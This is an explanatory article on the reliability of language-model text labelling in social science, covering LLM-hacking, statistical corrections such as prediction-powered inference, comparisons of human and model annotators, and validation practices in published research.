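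A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. Some of these false positives are expected from the number of attempts alone. With 90 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is about 99%. The tests here were not independent, because all the models labelled the same texts, but the 94.4% still measures how often a significant result was available to someone looking for one. The 26% is better evidence of what happens when a researcher picks one reasonable setup and reports the result honestly.

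The researchers also tried to predict when a conclusion would be wrong, but their statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation. Of the explained variation, 57% came from whether a significant difference had been found, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold and 8% from the F1 score. Whether the prompt contained examples accounted for 0.1%, and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01%.

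These small shares mean that no general style of prompt is reliably safe. They are consistent with the finding that changing the prompt can produce a false result, because a particular rewording can still change a particular result. A better prompt can also help by raising the F1 score, which is counted separately in the analysis.

The 31% warrants some caution for three reasons. The researchers treated the human labels as correct, although they removed texts on which annotators disagreed. A result close to the threshold can also change with almost any small difference, including a new set of human labels. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now well behind the best available.

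### Do newer models remove the problem?

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. They chose two questions where they knew no effect existed, so they did not have to treat human labels as the truth. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 AI had written. The answer should be none, because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. Across 9,161 pairs of food diaries, calories were lower on the second day half the time. The models judged 100 of these pairs.

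The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given them in batches of ten. A researcher could have published the batch result as a discovery. The five newest models did much better, labelling at most 2% of the reviews as AI-written under any combination.

On the food diaries, GPT-5.5 crossed the researchers' threshold for a false effect in five of the seven combinations that gave usable answers, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The threshold was low, requiring the model to choose the second day in 53% of pairs, which random guessing on 100 pairs would reach about 31% of the time. An ordinary one-sided test would require 59%, and only two results across all models reached that. The diary results show that answers still change with the prompt, but they are weak evidence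 that a researcher could easily get a significant false result from the newest models.

To guard against deliberate manipulation, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers preregister their work for a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. The researchers develop the prompt and the analysis on current models.
2. They publish the full plan with a date stamp, including rules for which future models qualify.
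3. They wait for the next qualifying model and run the plan on it.

Nobody can tune a prompt to a model before its release. In the tests, about 73% of the false effects found with one model disappeared with the next. The researchers also followed their own plan, which they registered on March 25, 2026, and the first qualifying model was Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced false effects with the previous model, only one did so again. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

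The plan limits the freedom to pick a convenient result, but it doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong. If the old and new models both label sarcasm as hostility, the professor will get the same mistaken 30% from each. She needs human labels to correct the figure.

### Correcting a share with a random sample

The team in the invented study already has what it needs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a share, the method starts with the model's figure for all the posts and adds the average difference between people and model in the sample:

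$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f_j\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model's label and $Y$ the human label, with 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. $N$ is the number of posts the model labelled, and $n$ is the number in the human sample. The model labelled 30% of all 10,000 posts hostile. In the sample the people found 24% and the model 31%, so the corrected share is

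$$0.30 + (0.24 - 0.31) = 0.23$$

The 95% interval reflects uncertainty about both parts:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 0.23 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.105}{500} + \frac{0.21}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.23 \pm 0.03$$

The value 0.105 is the variance of the differences between the human and machine labels, and 0.21 is the variance of the model's labels. The first term is ten times the second, so almost all the uncertainty comes from having checked only 500 posts. (The formula treats the checked posts and the full set as separate, which makes almost no difference here.)

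| Labels used | Share hostile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, uncorrected | 30% | 29% to 31% |
| 500 human labels only | 24% | 20% to 28% |
| Both, with correction | 23% | 20% to 26% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and the most misleading, because it accounts for chance but not for the model's mistakes. The corrected interval is about a fifth narrower than the one from the human labels alone. Without a model, the team would have needed about 790 human labels to get the same precision, so the model's 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 290 more human labels for this question.

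The idea is older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that their formula for estimating an average is the "difference estimator" from survey research, where statisticians have long combined a small sample with cheaper information about the whole population. They extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any kind of machine-learning system.

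If the model is poor, the original method can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by, in effect, giving the machine's labels a weight between 0 and 1 based on the quality of the predictions, so a useless model gets a weight near 0. The best weight in the invented study would be about 0.65, which gives 0.65 × 0.30 + (0.24 − 0.65 × 0.31), again about 23%, with an interval of 21% to 26%. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that researchers can also gain precision by keeping the model's probabilities. A post with a 55% predicted probability of being hostile then counts as 0.55 instead of 1.

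### What the correction depends on

The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but its assumptions about the sample are demanding. The team must know each post's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero. If the team draws 500 of 10,000 posts at random, each post has a 5% chance. If an assistant instead picks 500 interesting posts, nobody knows the chances, and the model's errors on those posts may differ from its errors on the rest.

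The human labels must also be correct, and the people who assign them must not see the model's answers. In the earlier example, reviewers who could see the model's suggestions labelled 28.8% of the sample hostile instead of 24%. If the team used those labels, the corrected share would be 0.30 + (0.288 − 0.31), or about 28%, with an interval from 26% to 30%. That interval would be narrower than the one from correct labels and would exclude the true share, because the model's mistakes that reviewers overlooked would count as agreement.

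A team that has used those 500 posts to improve its prompt needs a fresh sample for the correction, just as it does for testing the model.

Human labels may themselves be wrong. If trained annotators consistently misunderstand a dialect, using their labels to correct an estimate will move it towards their misunderstanding.

### Correcting a comparison

Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for studies that use labels as the outcome of a regression. It works in four steps:

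1. The researchers draw texts for human labelling with known probabilities.
2. They train a second statistical model to predict the human label from the machine's label and other information, such as the type of account.
3. They combine prediction and human label into a corrected value for every text.
4. They run the regression on the corrected values.

The corrected value for text $i$ is

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat g_i\right)$$

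Here $\hat g_i$ is the prediction from the second step, $\pi_i$ is the text's chance of selection, and $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 if not. The researchers split the data into parts and predict each part from the human labels in the others, so that a text's own label doesn't influence its prediction.

In the invented study, people agreed with 71% of the model's "hostile" labels, so a simple prediction for a post with that label is 0.71. If nobody checked the post, its corrected value stays at 0.71. If a person checked it and agreed, the value is 0.71 + 20 × 0.29, or about 6.5, because a post with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 posts. If the person disagreed, the value is about −13.5. Neither number makes sense as a label for one post, but the large values balance out, and their average is right even if the second model predicts badly.

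Egami and colleagues tested the method by estimating shares in 17 datasets, with only 100 human labels each. On the misinformation data, the bias of 9 points fell to almost nothing, and the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. But correction did not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. On a dataset of emotions, the typical error was 2.9 points without correction and 3.2 with it. Even so, the uncorrected intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time, so a researcher could not have known how far to trust them.

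As Egami and colleagues present it, the method requires the labels to be the outcome of the regression, not one of its explanatory variables. It also requires all the texts to be available before the human labelling starts, so the team can't apply last year's correction to this year's posts.

### Fewer false discoveries, more missed ones

Correcting for labelling errors usually widens the confidence interval, which makes small effects harder to detect. In the comparison of anonymous and named accounts, suppose that the 500 human labels are split evenly between the groups. The correction then raises the margin of error on the difference from about 2 points to about 6. If anonymous accounts really are 4 points more hostile, the corrected analysis will miss this roughly three times out of four. The uncorrected analysis would probably detect it, but would just as readily detect a difference created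 by the model's labelling errors.

The LLM-hacking experiments show this trade-off on a large scale. When researchers replaced some of the machine's labels with human ones but made no statistical correction, the false-positive rate stayed between 30% and 38%. Correction cut it sharply, in one case to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, the best strategy tested was to collect 1,000 human labels and ignore the model, which still left a risk of about 20%.

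This seems to contradict Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), who found in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* that both kinds of correction usually beat human labels alone. They took four datasets that experts had labelled in full, gave each method only some of the expert labels, and measured how far its regression coefficients were from those based on all the expert labels. Prediction-powered inference was closer than the human labels alone at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning was usually closer still, but on one dataset, also about misinformation, it did worse than both, and the researchers could not find out why.

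The two studies measure different things, since a method can bring a coefficient closer to its true value and still leave it on the wrong side of the significance threshold. Together they suggest that correction helps most when the professor wants to know how large a difference is, and less when she only wants to know whether one exists. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues also found that the methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the 100 that were enough to estimate a share may be too few for a regression with several variables.

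### Letting the model's confidence guide the sample

A team can get more from the same number of human labels by choosing more carefully which texts people label. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call their method confidence-driven inference. The model labels each text and outputs an estimate of how likely its label is to be right. As the human labels come in, a second program learns how these estimates relate to actual mistakes. Texts on which this program predicts a mistake are then more likely to go to people for labelling.

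Unlike ordinary routing, this method also gives confident labels a chance of being checked. The estimate weights each human label by the inverse of the post's chance of selection, so a doubtful post with a 50% chance counts as two posts, and a post with a 2% chance, on which the model seems certain, counts as fifty. If the model is confidently wrong about sarcasm, a few of those posts should reach a person and change the estimate substantially.

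Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on politeness in online requests, attitudes to global warming in headlines and political bias in news articles. The method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than a study using only human labels to reach the same precision. With 500 human labels, the gain was equivalent to having 30% to 319% more human labels. Random sampling that didn't weight the model's labels by their quality was sometimes worse than ignoring the model.

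A model's labels can agree with people's fairly well and still lead to the wrong conclusion. GPT-4o agreed with people more on the headlines task than on the other two, with a kappa of 0.57. The task tested whether headlines containing words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern. The human labels indicated that they were less likely to, but GPT-4o's labels indicated the opposite. The uncorrected intervals never contained the right answer, while those from the combined method contained it in 96% of trials.

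If the model's confidence isn't informative, the team may send people the wrong posts and get a less precise estimate than a simple random sample would give. The weighting still prevents the estimate from being systematically wrong, as long as the team records every selection probability.

### What can the researcher vouch for?

With a corrected estimate, the professor can answer for a result without having to defend each label. If a critic finds a friendly joke that the model labelled hostile, she can reply that she expected about 900 such mistakes and that the estimate of 23% allows for them. To challenge the estimate, the critic has to show a problem such as that the sample wasn't random, or that the annotators saw the model's labels or misread the codebook. If the team publishes both sets of labels and the selection probabilities, the critic can also repeat the calculation.

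The professor's assurance covers only the quantities she corrected. Her correction did not change the 10,000 labels in her files, so a colleague who uses them to compare two political parties needs a new correction, with enough human labels from each party. The estimate also can't be used to defend a decision about one person. If a platform suspended an account because of a "hostile" label in the dataset, the professor could not say whether that label was wrong, only that about 29% of the model's "hostile" labels are.

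Correction also doesn't prevent p-hacking. Thomas and colleagues note that a researcher can correct the labels from twenty prompts, get a valid estimate from each, and report only the most striking one. An interval that would be sound on its own is no longer sound once it has been selected for its result. To vouch for it, the professor would have to report the other nineteen or show that she had chosen the prompt before seeing any results.

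## Are human labels still the right standard?

The corrected figure of 23% hostile posts is only as accurate as the 500 human labels used to correct it. The blind test and the random audit also depend on human labels, because the team counts every mismatch between a person and the model as the model's mistake. If current models label as well as people do, the team may be paying for checks that add nothing, or even moving a good estimate towards the annotators' errors.

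People who defend human labels as the standard may mean that people label more accurately than models. Or they may mean that people must decide what a category means, since nothing in a post settles whether a sarcastic insult belongs under "hostile". Even if a model applied the professor's codebook more accurately than her assistants did, she would still have to decide what the codebook should say.

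### Do people and models disagree about the same texts?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text contained negative campaigning. For each task, 13 models and the paper's three researchers applied the same codebook to 100 randomly drawn texts. The researchers, doctoral students who had studied political science, did not practise the tasks or discuss hard cases, so that they would have only the information the models had.

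The table gives average agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha). It leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did much worse.

| Tasks | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| The seven on which people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| The seven on which people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched one person's label on about 89% of texts where the other two people agreed, but on only 66% of texts where the other two differed. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts, as did 165 crowd workers who each labelled 20 texts. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often than the models did.

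If people and models have trouble with the same texts, the cause may be an unclear text or an unclear rule. To test this, the researchers rewrote the codebook for one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with them reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

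The comparison is weaker evidence about experienced annotators. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more than the study's annotators did. On the harder tasks, the annotators agreed barely more than expected by chance, so matching them is not a high standard for a model.

The same level of agreement also doesn't guarantee the same counts, as the kappa values in the invented study showed. A model could agree with each annotator as well as the annotators agree with one another and still label too many posts as hostile.

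The study therefore weakens the claim that people label more accurately, at least when they have no training in the task. Its codebook experiment supports the claim about meaning, because the improvement came from people deciding more precisely what to count. But a precise rule can still be a bad one. If the professor counted every post with a swear word as hostile, her annotators would agree almost perfectly, but they would be measuring swearing rather than hostility.

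### What a blind expert preferred

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five models label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several. The researchers measured agreement between two sets of codes, $A$ and $B$, by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either:

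$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one annotator chooses "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another chooses only "Grading", the similarity is 1/2. The average similarity was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so unlike in the political science study, people agreed with one another much more than with the models. They had settled borderline cases together over three rounds of calibration, which probably gave them a shared interpretation of the labels that the models lacked.

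On the usual view, 0.30 against 0.52 would mean that the models had labelled worse. Liu and colleagues checked this by asking an education researcher with school teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, to compare pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing where either set came from. Of the 515 human-model comparisons that produced a clear choice, the expert preferred the human codes in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). If the expert had no real preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 54% of the time (p = 0.537). The 95% interval for the human share runs from 47% to 56%, so a modest preference either way remains possible.

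The near tie also depends on which models were included. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people and Gemini 3.5 Flash 58%, while GPT-5.5 won 49%, GPT-4o 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. The three best models together won about 55%, though choosing them after seeing the results inflates that figure. A team that replaced its annotators with the cheapest model could easily end up with worse labels.

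For codes that only one side had applied, the researchers counted how often the expert endorsed their use. They combined these rates with the agreement scores to sort 49 of the 72 codes:

| Best way to handle the code | Number of codes | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Automate it, in two cases with light human review | 6 | Agreement above 0.40, and the expert endorsed the model's uses about as often as people's, or more. "Grading" is an example. |
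| Prefer the model | 12 | Low agreement, but the expert endorsed the model's uses more often. For "Inquiry and Deep Questions" the rates were 65% for models and 23% for people. |
| Keep people | 15 | The expert endorsed people's uses two to five times as often. For "Tiered Scaffolding", support adapted to pupils' levels, the rates were 86% for people and 27% for models. |
| Triage: accept confident labels, send the rest to people | 16 | Agreement between 0.20 and 0.40, and adequate endorsement of the model's uses. |

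The codes that needed people tended to depend on a teaching purpose that was implied but not stated in the message. Before triaging labels by confidence, a team must test whether the chosen model's confidence predicts good labels on the team's own codebook. GPT-4o's reported confidence never exceeded 0.9, so a threshold at that level would send all its labels to people.

### How much can one expert settle?

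Human annotators can agree with each other and still label poorly, and a single expert's review is enough to show this. The annotators agreed fairly well on when to apply a code for skills in English language arts, for example, but the expert endorsed 30% of their disputed uses, compared with 61% of the models'.

It is much harder to conclude that the human annotators were wrong. They had worked out together how broadly to apply the codes, and the expert, who had not taken part, may have preferred a broader reading. If so, the dispute is about what the code should mean, and the expert's preference for the models' labels doesn't make them more accurate under the team's definition. Liu and colleagues accept that another expert might have sided with the annotators.

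The expert may also have found fuller answers more convincing. The three best models averaged 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people, while GPT-4o, which did badly, left 41% of messages without any code. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The evidence for individual codes is even weaker. A typical code had only 18 disputed cases, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. Before permanently assigning a code to a model, a team would want more cases, several experts, and a measure of how well those experts agree. Two of the seven researchers work for a company, Colleague AI, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

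### A test for replacing an annotator

A team that cannot establish the true labels can ask whether the model would be as good a colleague as another human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this question into a procedure:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
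2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they compare how well the model and that person match the remaining people.
3. They calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and how often the person does at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
4. They test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
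5. They repeat this for each person and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose, in the invented study, that the researchers set annotator B aside and compare B with the model on 100 posts. The two match the other annotators equally well on 80 posts, B does better on 12 and the model does better on 8. Then $\rho^h$ is 0.92 and $\rho^f$ is 0.88. With the allowance for skilled annotators, the model beats B (p = 0.008), although it did slightly worse. With the smaller allowance for crowd workers, it doesn't (p = 0.09). Whether the model can replace people therefore depends partly on how much quality a team will give up to save money. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, even though theirs may be the judgement a team most needs.

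At least one of the six models in the original experiments passed on nine of ten datasets, but results could differ within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a version of the original test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. The team includes all three inventors of the original. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check whether disagreement grows by more than a set limit, 10% by default. With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%, and none passed on a dataset of hate speech. With the best prompting technique for each model, the share rose to 47%. The models included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even recent systems often failed.

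The newer test seems to track accuracy where the right answers are known. On a set of photographs with established labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Of these, 8 passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

No such answers exist for hostile posts, and both tests use the annotators' shared judgments as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect advantage score. A model therefore scores lower when it correctly recognises a threat that most annotators missed. If the annotators and the model misread a dialect in the same way, the model can pass despite the error. Omar and colleagues say this limitation applies to every test based on human labels.

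### Can a team check labels without people?

An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond has proposed doing without human labels altogether. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, starts from the idea that a good label should help to reconstruct the text it describes. If a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report "negative", Hansen has a model write many new passages on the same broad subject that are also supposed to be negative. She then measures how close they are in meaning to the original:

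$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(y,\hat y_i)$$

Here $y$ is the original passage and $\hat y_i$ is one of the $N$ new ones. A separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. To set a threshold, Hansen calculates the same score for passages that the model wrote to fit the label. She rejects the label if the original passage scores lower than 95% of those passages.

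The method also has two preliminary tests. The model should label as negative nearly all the passages it wrote to be negative, and passages written for different labels should clearly differ from one another. If either test fails, the method yields no verdict.

The label for the bank's report narrowly passed, scoring 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620. The label "negative" failed on a joking exchange between Reddit users about interest rates, to which even a human reader would struggle to assign a single sentiment. On a finer scale, the model classified its own "mostly negative" passages as mostly negative only 5% to 7% of the time, so the method could not validate that label.

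Hansen also tried the method on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. On sentences where the human annotators all agreed, the method accepted 82% of the model's labels, and 92% of the model's labels matched the human ones. On sentences with less agreement, the figures were 68% and 65%. When people had chosen "neutral" and the model "positive", the method accepted the model's label about half the time. Hansen thinks people may choose "neutral" when they are unsure, and that the model sometimes detected news that could move a share price. But the data contain no independent answer to show which label was right.

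The method assumes that each passage has one true label and that a model able to recognise a category can also write examples of it. The second assumption is a problem for hostility because, as Hansen points out, a model may recognise hate speech correctly but refuse to write it.

Circularity is also a risk. Hansen shows that the preliminary tests catch most cases in which labelling and writing go wrong together, except when the errors cancel out, which she considers highly unlikely. But a single misunderstanding could make them cancel out. If a model takes slang for hostility, it may label a friendly, slangy post "hostile", write slangy posts when asked for hostile ones, and label those "hostile" too. The model could then pass every test even though the label was still wrong.

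Hansen's framework therefore offers evidence about whether a model uses a category consistently, but the researcher still has to supply the category. To measure whether passages were clear or vague, Hansen had to define both terms in the prompts, because without definitions the model recognised its own passages from the bank's report only 65% of the time.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A model can give the right label without applying the researcher's definition of the category. In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) calls it a shortcut when the model relies instead on some feature of the text that usually goes with the category. Pita argues that agreement with people shows the labels are reliable but cannot show whether the model measured the concept or something that accompanies it.

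One of his examples comes from interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. Four models labelled 2,407 interviews, and for 10 of the 19 codes their errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. For the code for low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to create a relationship that was not in the interviews. A classifier trained on human labels had this problem with only one code, so the task wasn't simply too hard.

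People also use shortcuts. In one experiment, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with one another but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. According to Pita, both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although such words weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Here the agreement came from a shared mistake, which counts against human labels as a standard as much as against the model's.

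Whether a model's shortcut matters depends on how the model is used. If it relies on slang to recognise hostility, the professor can use a random sample to correct its overall count. But the model may still mislead her when she compares groups that use slang differently, or when she reuses it a year later on posts with new slang.

Pita proposes breaking a concept into yes-or-no questions and combining the answers by a stated rule. The model must support each answer with a quotation from the text. For hostility, a team might ask whether the post attacks somebody and whether the attack is sincere. If the model labeled a joking insult as hostile, the team could see that it had answered the second question wrong. Researchers still choose the questions from their theory and fit the rule to human labels. Pita has not yet published a full demonstration, so it is unclear how much the method improves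 labels in practice.

### Whose definition does the model apply?

The message "you are awful at this" might count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but it might not under a definition of hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez of Caltech (2026), uses this example to explain why a model needs the researcher's definition and why that may not be enough.

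The group tested nine models on five datasets with different definitions of toxic, hateful or offensive language. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and compared the explanation with the official definition. Models labelled more accurately when the two were similar. When a model got an item wrong without detailed instructions, a better prompt corrected the mistake only 34.8% of the time, and mistakes made with high confidence were especially hard to correct.

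The researchers also gave the models definitions that did not fit the task. The models marked fewer items as toxic under a narrow definition and more under a broad one, but remained just as confident. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), which reports this work, warns that models will confidently apply an incorrect definition if a researcher provides one. A team therefore can't use a model's confidence to tell whether it is applying the right definition.

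These results show a use for human labels even if people are no more accurate than the model. When the professor labels posts herself, or settles disagreements between her assistants, she shows in concrete cases what she means by "hostile". She can then compare the model's labels with those decisions to check whether they follow her definition or the model's default one. Labels from people who have never discussed her definition are much less useful for this because those people bring their own definitions, so a label isn't the right standard for her concept just because a human made it.

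### When disagreement is the finding

Sometimes no single label is right because people understand a post differently. Suppose ten people read a joke in a regional dialect. Seven who don't speak the dialect call it hostile, and three who do call it friendly. A majority vote records "hostile" and hides the fact that the label depends on whether the reader speaks the dialect.

In simulations with one large and one small group of annotators, Omar and colleagues found that a model following the larger group usually passed their alternative annotator test, while one following the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If a study is about different perspectives, they suggest running the test separately for each group. Where the groups are unknown, they propose a stricter version in which a model also fails if it makes the labels agree too much, because this hides variation between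 people.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* describes another way to keep disagreement in the result. Researchers calculate the result twice, once with all the ambiguous texts in the category and once with none. Suppose 2,100 of the 10,000 posts in the invented study are clearly hostile and another 500 could reasonably go either way. The share of hostile posts then lies between 21% and 26%. A confidence interval reflects chance, but this range comes from ambiguity in the posts and the labelling rule, so labelling more posts would not narrow it.

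The team would use disagreement between several models as a guide to which of the 10,000 posts are ambiguous, so that people don't have to read them all. It would correct this guide with a random sample in which people decide whether each post has a second defensible reading. The calculation also assumes that the labels on clear posts are correct, so the team still needs the usual checks on accuracy. If most posts are ambiguous, the range becomes too wide to be useful, and the team probably needs a better codebook or a different question.

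### Can researchers delegate interpretation?

Some qualitative researchers reject the idea of a correct label. In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher develops themes by closely reading material such as interviews, and treats her own background and viewpoint as part of the analysis. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed the approach, "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026).

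They are among the lead signatories of an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), which 419 researchers from 32 countries supported. The letter argues that such analysis requires a human with their own position. Glessmer summarises its three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content.

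Replies soon followed in the same journal, *Qualitative Inquiry*. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that complete rejection could close off new methods and isolate qualitative research, and they call for critical engagement instead. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes a categorical ban. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI includes many models, some of which researchers can inspect and configure, and that the models' attention to context suits qualitative work. An opinion article in Times Higher Education, *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, objects that the letter allows no exceptions or safeguards.

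Evidence about accuracy cannot settle this dispute. If an analysis is meant to have a researcher work out what the interviews mean from her own position, a model that produced identical themes would not have done that work for her. This argument does not depend on the letter's more contestable claim that models cannot make meaning. It applies only to research with that purpose, however. A team that wants to count the posts that meet a written definition is using a different method, in which labels can be right or wrong.

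Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She wants researchers to ask who holds authority over the knowledge a study produces, and to distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. On this view, a researcher might use a model to find passages about housing in her interviews but decide what they mean herself.

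The boundary between sorting and interpreting is not always clear. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of meaning-making: describing what a text states, sorting it into categories, inferring what it implies, and explaining it through an outside theory. They mapped 300 items of qualitative research and found that most systems based on language models stayed at the lower levels. Marking posts as hostile can require inference as well as sorting, because recognising a sarcastic insult means inferring what the writer meant. The professor can let a model make that inference thousands of times under a rule she has chosen and tested. If she has no rule for sarcasm, she also leaves the model to decide what "hostile" means each time it labels a post.

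## How can automation replace judgment without anyone deciding that it should?

A research team can hand its judgment to a model over several projects without ever discussing whether it should. Suppose the professor's team, after the invented study of 10,000 posts, turns to a second platform. It reuses the prompt and, because the first check went well, has people label 200 posts instead of 500. For a third study, it pays a company to label the posts used in the check. By the fourth, the student who wrote the rule on sarcasm has graduated, and a second model settles cases where the company's annotators disagree. Each change saves money and has a sensible reason, and the team can report in all four papers that people validated the labels. Yet by the fourth study, perhaps nobody on the team has read a post and decided whether it was hostile.

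### Thin checks in leading journals

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Meera Desai, Dallas Card and Abigail Jacobs examined how far published research checks its machine measurements. They collected 2,143 articles that eight flagship journals published between 2022 and September 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as sentiment. Of the 50 measurement tasks in these articles, 47 were labelling, and in the other three the model simulated people answering a survey.

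Desai and colleagues rated 38 of the 50 tasks as highly central to an article's claims. In 17 of these, the model's output went into the main analysis, and in the other 21 the article tested how well a model performs a social science task.

The researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, in six articles, and five of those tasks produced measurements for the main study. For 39 tasks (38 in one of the paper's charts), they compared the model's output with another measurement of the same concept. People supplied the other measurement for 30 tasks, and another computer method supplied it for 16, some of which also used human data.

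"Validated" can therefore describe a check that involved hardly any human judgment. In eight tasks, the machine's labels were compared with the output of an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words in psychological categories. Nobody had tested the tool on the task in six of those eight cases. Where people supplied the comparison labels, there were sometimes very few, such as 50 for a collection of 68,000 posts.

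Researchers also let the model decide what their concepts meant. In 29 tasks, they named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, for example by asking only whether a post was offensive. Only four tasks had a prompt with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues found vague codebooks for human annotators too, but people who share training or meet to discuss cases can develop a common understanding. A model given an undefined word applies a meaning that nobody on the team chose and nobody can trace to a particular school of thought.

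These counts cover only what the articles report, so some teams may have run checks they didn't mention. They also cover a single period, so they can't show whether checks are becoming rarer. One article suggests how gaps arise. Its researchers had a model label headlines for four concepts but validated only the one that mattered most to their question. They clearly knew how to check a label, and Desai and colleagues suspect that such gaps come more from priorities than from a lack of methods.

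### When hired annotators use a model

A team that pays people for labels may still receive a model's labels. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text in, and used a classifier to detect model-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

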